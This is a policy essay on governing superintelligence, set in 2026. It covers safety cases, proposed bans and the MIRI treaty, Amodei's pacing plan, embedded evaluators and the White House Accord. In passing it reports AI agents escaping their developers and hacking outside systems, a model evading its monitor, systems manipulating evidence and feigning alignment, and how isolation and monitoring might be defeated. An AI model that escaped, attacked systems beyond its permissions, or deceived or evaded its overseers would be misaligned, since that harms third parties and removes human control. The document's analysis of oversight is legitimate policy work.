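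Developers usually combine several imperfect arguments for safety. If isolation, monitoring and good training each failed once in 100 attempts, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. That might be a fair estimate for an ordinary program, but a system clever enough to notice one weakness would probably look for the others too, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 100.

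#### A system that outthinks its examiners

Superintelligence makes all of these arguments harder to check. Anthropic warns that by then AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and that AI systems could have manipulated key evidence. An examiner who can't follow the system's reasoning may not be able to tell whether a persuasive safety case is sound.

OpenAI hopes to use AI to help with the checking. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it looks for safety methods that improve as models improve, but admits that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". People might check one model, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and continue upwards. If each of ten checks were 95% reliable, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. Better checks would help, but an early mistake could also spoil every later check.

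A safety case could instead depend on limiting what the system can do. For example, a superintelligence might run on computers with no network connection and be able to write only mathematical proofs. A small program that people fully understand would check each proof, and only the result, correct or incorrect, would leave the building. An examiner could assess the wiring and the small program without understanding the superintelligence. There might still be a way out that nobody had thought of, but this argument is much easier to examine than a claim about the system's intentions.

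Hardly anyone wants to build a superintelligence just to get yes-or-no answers to mathematical questions. Letting people read its proofs would make it more useful but would also give it a way to influence them. If it ran a laboratory or a company, most of the original argument would no longer apply. A convincing safety case therefore seems possible for some narrow uses, but nobody yet knows how to make one for a superintelligence working freely in the world. A conditional rule that required such a case would in effect ban that use until somebody worked out how to make one.

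## Banning superintelligence until conditions are met

Some campaigners want governments to make it illegal to build a superintelligence. They argue that if a system might escape human control, and nobody could recover from the first failure, the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to build it to show that it is safe, not on critics to show that it is dangerous.

In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares developing superintelligence to the first atomic test in 1945. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Nobody has a similarly reassuring calculation for superintelligence, and Browne says leading AI scientists see no way to control it.

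Scher and colleagues, the MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty against superintelligence, compare the risk from AI with the risks nuclear regulators guard against. Many experts think there is about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The 10% figure comes from guesses, but even a 1% chance would be far above what regulators accept elsewhere.

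### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

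The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the letter and later signed the Pro-Human declaration.

The sentence doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a higher bar than outperforming the most capable people. A company could therefore build a system that matched the best human researchers without breaking the ban. If that system then began improving itself, it might become superintelligent before anyone could enforce the ban, so a workable ban has to cover systems well below superintelligence.

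The statement gives no way to measure whether either condition has been met. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. Consensus on safety was clearly a long way off, but nobody has said how small that 38% would have to become. The public currently favours the ban. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of respondents in the institute's own American poll agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The statement also doesn't specify whose support would count if, for example, Americans approved of superintelligence and Indians didn't.

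### How the MIRI treaty would work

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues described a treaty that could impose such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead it. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if only those two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore try to bring in every other country, partly by denying AI chips to those that stayed out.

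The two governments would form an executive council, which could later admit others, and each member would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan is a problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its facilities even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

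#### Training

Members would forbid training above the treaty's compute limit. For a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and wait for written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. People could keep using existing models, since nobody can recall the ones already public. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would stop anyone from improving those models much through further training.

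The treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so members would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to build one.

#### Chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 top AI chips on its territory and put it in a declared facility. Intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are. Governments could trace smaller ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblower tips, and interviews with the technicians who build them. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

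Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because the industry depends on very few companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

Inspectors then have to check what the chips are doing. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training while letting people use existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

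#### Research

The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "normally a bad idea". They cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in under three weeks, so limits on chips would fail without limits on research.

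Members would prohibit or monitor research on better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

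They find a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, creates it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled.

#### Breaches

A member that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, which the executive council would have to approve. If someone turned out to be building a superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. Scher and colleagues note that chips concentrated in a few places are easier to disable. They consider a superintelligence built outside the treaty to be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. It is hard to see how members could disable the data centres of a nuclear-armed country without risking a nuclear war.

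#### What the drafters admit

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI abilities, ending America's lead, exposing some secrets to foreign inspectors and hurting financial markets. Neither government wanted it when they wrote. The chips would survive, so a country that left the treaty could start training quickly, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. The treaty could also fail if someone found a way to build powerful AI with few chips.

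In August 2025 existing models didn't seem able to do much AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training and let people run the old models. Scher and colleagues warned that a later treaty might need more intrusive checks on what people used their models for. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so a treaty signed today would probably need those checks, though nobody knows how well they would work.

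### Aguirre's plan

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. The prohibition would mainly cover a runaway to superintelligence, and its definitions should be as precise as possible. General systems that already exist have too many grey areas for precise definitions, so he would have strong institutions manage them. He would also allow powerful tools, as long as they lack autonomy, generality or intelligence.

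He relies on hardware more than the MIRI treaty does. Many phones run only software that the manufacturer has approved, and AI chips could have similar locks. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It might also stop after a licensed number of operations until a regulator renewed its permission, so the regulator could turn off a model by not renewing.

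Aguirre thinks such locks have generally proved quite secure. Scher and colleagues expect owners to get around the current versions and estimate that good ones are two to five years away, so they want inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues are probably right for now, because a government trying to unlock its own AI chips would have far more time and money than a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

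Aguirre's demands had become more urgent by September 2026, after several AI systems had escaped from their developers. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. It also asked countries to keep companies that can't meet basic safety requirements out of their markets. That last measure could work without a treaty. A country with no frontier developer can't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, but it can still close its market to these companies.

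### Miotti's national bans

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with national laws. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in September, urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His June essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues more fully that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries, which would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He thinks the chance to do this may disappear within a few years, as better methods and smaller chips make such projects harder to spot.

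In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government won't back this one.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* shows what a national ban would involve. It defines a superintelligence as a system able to seriously damage national security by making the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police ineffective. A system could meet that definition without being better than people at most intellectual work.

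ControlAI would also restrict what it calls precursors. These include computing power, skills such as hacking and manipulating people, and AI research in which an AI chooses the methods without a person approving each main stage. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The ban on automated research could apply to work that companies are doing now, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait until a superintelligence existed. The rules on skills are harder to defend. A British firm might be committing a crime if it trained an AI to break into hospital networks, even if it did so to warn the hospitals about weaknesses. Deliberately improving an AI's ability to hack on its own could count as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence.

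ControlAI's draft has no conditions for lifting the ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar would make their ban permanent, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. A later legislature could repeal either law, but repeal is a much looser test than scientific consensus.

Aguirre points out that companies can usually escape a local ban by moving. Miotti would agree that a national law isn't enough. ControlAI's draft would require the British government to seek a treaty and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year about it.

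### Objections to a ban

#### Inspectors couldn't verify it

Miotti replies that AI data centres use as much power as small cities and are easy to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

That works for large sites. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find hidden clusters, and how long training would take on each, assuming every chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

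| Top AI chips | Finding them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100 | Probably difficult | 8 months | 63 years |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 4 years | About 400 years |

A secret project on the scale of 10^26 FLOP would probably be found, or take too long to matter. But a violator with 1,000 hidden chips could pass the treaty's limit in about three weeks. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because the limit is deliberately low, but several leading models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Better methods would make hidden clusters more dangerous every year, so verification depends on stopping research, which satellites can't detect.

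#### Rivals would defect

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that no Western leader will risk falling behind in an arms race, and compares the ban to asking oil companies to stop drilling during an energy crisis. The writer also thinks it is humanity's destiny to create superintelligent "mind children".

Supporters reply that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that even North Korea hasn't used its nuclear weapons. The example is awkward because North Korea did build those weapons, and a ban on superintelligence has to prevent anyone from building it.

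Two governments that both fear superintelligence could sign a treaty or race to build it, depending on whether they can check on each other. Suppose both believe that building it carries a 10% risk of extinction. They are both better off stopping if each trusts the other to stop, but if each expects the other to carry on, stopping alone leaves most of the risk in place and gives a rival the power that comes from building it first.

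Aguirre notes that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The MIRI treaty has no chance without the United States.

#### People would lose the benefits

Supporters answer that people could keep current AI systems and go on developing specialised ones, such as those for medicine. Scher and colleagues accept that people would still lose some benefits.

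Whether a ban would save lives overall depends on how long it lasts. As a rough estimate, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million deaths on average, and about 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all of those yearly deaths, a ban that removed the whole risk would still save more lives than the delay would lose for at least its first 13 years. If the superintelligence could prevent only a quarter of them, that period would be more than 50 years. If the ban only halved the risk, both periods would halve.

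Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, so if the most optimistic view of superintelligence is right, the ban could cause more deaths than it prevented. This count excludes people not yet born. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will accept a far longer delay, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

#### The conditions might never be met

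Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he thinks the ban would logically lead to an officially approved institution for building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues more or less accept this. They suggest that governments might lift the ban once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't fully answer Ball. Methods that work on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, and the ban would stop researchers from training the models in between, so lifting it would still require some faith that the methods would work.

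Supporters can reply that if nobody ever finds good evidence of safety, the ban should stay. This follows from where they put the burden of proof, but it also means some people who sign up for a pause may end up with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

#### Enforcement would concentrate power

Ball also worries that a ban would give superintelligence to governments, which already have armies and police. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the powers to monitor data centres and track researchers.

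They reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it with hardly any public oversight. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the same book's website, adds that states already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. But chemical weapons have few uses outside war, whereas monitoring AI research would affect thousands of university staff and a huge industry. The treaty would also give two governments vetoes over limits that bind everyone else.

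Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has proposed the opposite approach to superintelligence, which is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", Gizmodo reported. That would spread power if people could direct a superintelligence. Supporters of a ban don't believe people could, and if they are right, distributing more copies would only add to the danger.

### Amodei's preference for slowing down

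Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. His company still builds more capable models because, as it said when it loosened its safety policy, less careful developers would carry on if it stopped. In February 2026 Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries slowed down too.

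Scher and colleagues agree with him that stopping alone achieves little, but they disagree about what countries should do if they can act together. A complete halt to large training runs might be easier to check than a slowdown, because an inspector who found a large run would know at once that it was illegal. Under a slowdown, the inspector would have to judge whether the run was too big or had come too soon.

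A slowdown would also let people keep getting some of the benefits and let researchers test their safety methods on gradually stronger systems, which a halt would prevent. But one of those systems might be impossible to control. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project also prefers delay to a permanent ban and would put off superintelligence until 2040.

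## Slowing development and checking that companies comply

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. Companies go on training more capable models but take longer over each one, whereas a ban like the MIRI treaty would stop large training runs. A developer that could finish its next model in four months might take eight, and spend the extra four on testing and repairs.

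Slower progress also makes conditional rules easier to write, because developers can wait until models are closer to being dangerous before they start building safeguards.

### What the extra time is for

Dario Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two to study how models misbehave, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk, though he used to see little point in slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. That year's models couldn't deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so studying them for those dangers was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

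Progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei also cites the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

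In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that last belief. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks from future systems very small. Much of the disagreement between supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban is about how long that work would take. Pacing is enough if two more years of research would make superintelligence controllable, but if the problem needs 20 years,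 pacing only delays the disaster by two years.

### Amodei's plan

The September plan has three parts, which governments and companies need not carry out strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

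Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators straight away, without waiting for competitors. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other companies.

In November he outlined a possible American law with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also cap the speed of AI research done by AI, so that it never became "full recursive self-improvement", and would slow the frontier more generally. State law already requires part of the risk assessment. Anthropic's June policy framework, which Amodei had introduced, would require each frontier developer to hire at least one qualified outsider to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. The last three principles go beyond that framework.

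Amodei wants these principles to be a minimum, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. States could go further in most areas, and a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, and adds that the threat of lawsuits isn't enough on its own because companies' incentives don't match the public's.

#### How a speed limit might work

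Invented numbers can illustrate the case for a speed limit. Suppose a company's next generation of AI takes 12 months to build. Each generation helps build its successor, so each takes half as long as the one before. A regulator sets a minimum of six months between generations.

| Generation | Finished without a limit | Finished with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| 2 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
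| 3 | Month 21 | Month 24 |
| 4 | Month 22.5 | Month 30 |
| 5 | Month 23.25 | Month 36 |

The limit doesn't slow the company at first, but it delays the fifth generation by just over a year, which is about the delay Amodei hopes for. Without the limit, every later generation would also arrive before month 24. In reality, the halving couldn't continue for long, because experiments take time and chips are scarce.

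A company could evade this limit by making each generation a bigger improvement on the last, so the regulator would also have to cap the size of each improvement. Anthropic's best internal models gained 10.5 points on its capability index between August and November 2026. A cap of five points a quarter would have spread that gain over about six months, but only if the index measured the right thing and the company didn't game it.

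The regulator could restrict the research process instead. It might require a person to approve every major experiment, or cap the computing power that AI agents may use for AI research. An inspector can check both without judging how capable a model is. But the approvals could become a formality if an agent proposed 500 experiments a day and one researcher had to approve them all.

Whichever form the limit took, it would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Those are the models that do the research, and a company trying to improve them quickly does not need to sell them.

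### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable AI may become rather than how fast it is developed. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a suggested measure. A company could reach the current limit as fast as it liked, but would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going past it. The limits would loosen as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

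Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, and what would happen to those that didn't. These are the parts of a rule that cost a company money. Without an outside checker, each developer would decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, as OpenAI did before releasing Astra.

A limit tied to human ability can also rise without any improvement in safeguards, because people now do much of their work with AI. Suppose the limit for models is 20% above the best human score on some test. If the best people score 100, the limit is 120. If models at that limit then help people score 130, the limit rises to 156. Counting only unaided people would avoid this, but their abilities change so slowly from year to year that the clause about human growth would have almost no effect.

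### What an embedded evaluator does

Someone has to check that companies comply with any limit. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", so even a long report can leave out the fact that matters most. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026), who grades companies on their documentation, calls this admission the most important line in his September essay.

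An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company and can look for that fact. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. The team's six members have Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

#### What they see

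Outside testers usually get a finished model and a few weeks to test it. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and question employees directly. They then compare what they find with what the company has promised.

When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, no monitor was running on the model involved. An outsider testing the finished model would probably never have known that. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal systems could have asked for the monitoring log, found that there wasn't one, and raised the alarm before the break-in.

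Six evaluators can't examine every project at a large AI company. Suppose a company has 1,000 research projects and one of them is breaking the rules. If each evaluator examines five projects a week, chosen at random, the team has a 3% chance of finding the bad one in any week. Over a year the chance rises to about 79%, but if the project lasts only a month, it is about 11%. Evaluators could improve those odds by concentrating on the riskiest projects, but they would still depend heavily on employees willing to tell them where to look.

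Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anthropic also wants evaluators who understand how a test can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

#### Whom they tell

METR will publish its results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details. The company says some of this information would help attackers and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive.

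Some redaction is reasonable, since nobody should publish instructions for getting past a safeguard. But a company could also argue that an alarming figure is sensitive, so that "the model evaded its monitor in 40% of trials" becomes "the model sometimes evaded its monitor". METR could reduce this problem by publishing the number of redactions and a general reason for each.

The right to publish matters because a company can ignore a warning from its own staff more easily than one from someone who can put it in a public report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

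#### Who pays them

In September Anthropic also hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. An obvious flaw, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that it is funding its own evaluator. The company thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

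Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator that hopes to renew a large contract with that company has a similar reason to be lenient. Under a pooled system, every frontier developer might instead pay a fee into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and assign the evaluators. A developer that disliked its evaluators couldn't replace them with more lenient ones.

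Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Accenture knows how customers use the models. But Accenture would hurt its own business if it wrote a report that frightened customers away from AI.

#### The comparison with banks

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and threatens enormous fines. He thinks monitoring doesn't work without that force.

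| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The company invited them | The law requires it |
| Whom they report to | The public, after some redactions | A government regulator |
| Who pays | Anthropic, in Accenture's case | Often the banks, through compulsory fees |
| If the company ignores them | Bad publicity | Orders and fines |
| Who can send them away | The company | Nobody at the bank |

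Banks often pay for their supervisors too, but a bank that dislikes its supervisor's findings can't cut the fee. Who controls the money may therefore matter more than where it comes from.

But legal force alone isn't enough. Supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they hadn't made the bank fix those weaknesses quickly enough. Supervisors of an AI company might have even less time, since a bank can take years to get into trouble, while OpenAI's July and September escapes were two months apart.

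### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has its own superintelligence team, is not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company.

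The accord fills one page, with a second for the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
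3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies use much the same arrangement for their accounts. Its main strength is that bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive. But a board has a duty to the company, and its members may hesitate to delay a model worth billions of dollars.

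The accord supports steps similar to Amodei's, as he has pointed out, but the overlap is limited. An auditor who visits once a year and reads the company's paperwork could satisfy the third layer, while an embedded evaluator would be in the building every day. More importantly, the accord addresses whether controls work and sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. Basu sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

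The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

#### Who audits the auditors

Auditors have complained that the accord has no rules for auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the people auditing AI, and calls the gap a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so tighter rules would probably bring it business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

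They have a commercial interest, but they are right about the incentive. If one firm offers a thorough audit for $5 million and another offers a quick one for $500,000, and both satisfy the accord, a company that only wants the certificate will choose the cheaper one. A regulator could prevent this by licensing auditors and taking licences away from those who miss obvious problems. This would be harder for AI than for financial accounts, because nobody has settled what a competent audit of a frontier model includes.

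### Agreeing on a pace

A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so the later parts of Amodei's plan depend on an agreement. The idea has some support within the industry. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay, as Karpf notes, and employees of frontier laboratories have written an open letter on pacing.

#### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to sell less or improve their products more slowly. If two carmakers agreed to delay a better engine for a year, their customers could sue. An agreement to delay a better AI model looks similar. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

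Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. To win, the subscribers would normally have to show that the companies had made an agreement. Public support for the same idea from several executives may be evidence of one, but it isn't enough by itself.

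Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Each may be right about different activities. Two companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw without much legal risk, but a joint promise to delay their next models for six months is close to what antitrust law was written to stop. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

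Legislation would largely remove the problem. If Congress limited how fast companies could develop AI, they would be obeying the law and would not need to make a deal with each other. Legislation would also give the public some protection against companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices high.

#### China

The United States can't slow down much on its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that it leads the nearest Chinese company by about six months. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese kept up the old American pace, the lead would be gone in about a year. The Americans would have gained six months of extra time, less than the year or two Amodei wants.

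He therefore favors holding safety talks with China while restricting AI chip sales to it. Mowshowitz agrees that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the restrictions slow Chinese companies down, American ones can slow down too without losing their lead. But the two policies also conflict, because Chinese officials may see little reason to accept a common pace from a country that is trying to keep them behind, much as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan.

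Contacts between the US and China have been modest so far. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed them. If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. A hotline requires no inspectors and no agreement on how fast to develop AI, which is probably why it was possible while Trump was rejecting international schemes to govern AI.

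Britain has proposed a compact through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. G20 commitments are usually political promises that no court can enforce, so a compact would not settle how countries could check on each other.

### Whether companies should set their own pace

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei means what he writes but puts his business ahead of his conscience. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the September essay appeared, and Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Karpf thinks that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any part that got in its way. A slowdown that everyone joins also tends to keep the leading company ahead.

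Karpf thinks pay would ruin the evaluators' independence even if everyone meant well. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money comes from people with a stake in the company's success. Karpf compares the likely result to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Coincidentally, a day after he published this, Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, which began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm.

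Low pay looks easier to fix than dependence on the company. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, enough for 500 salaries of $400,000. But Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". METR's right to publish has some value, but it ends if METR loses its access.

Karpf would rather have the government oversee AI companies. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding them liable for harm. That would help with harms that have already happened, but it is less useful for pacing, which aims to slow a company down before anyone gets hurt.

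The November essay answers part of Karpf's criticism, because it mostly discusses laws that would also bind Anthropic. A company that only wanted to protect itself would also be unlikely to defend stricter state laws and its own liability in court. But Anthropic can support a law for years without having to obey it, and meanwhile it sets its own pace of development.

Amodei argues for going first because good practices spread. He tells new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, which could give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. He also considers the best current practice "woefully inadequate", in which case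 copying it won't be enough.

Voluntary schemes can also prepare for law by showing what works. According to Anthropic, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so a legislature that required such evaluators now would have to guess at both. After a year at Anthropic, METR should know how many people the job takes, whether employees talk freely, and what the company tries to withhold. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, and by the time it did, it would have some experience to draw on.

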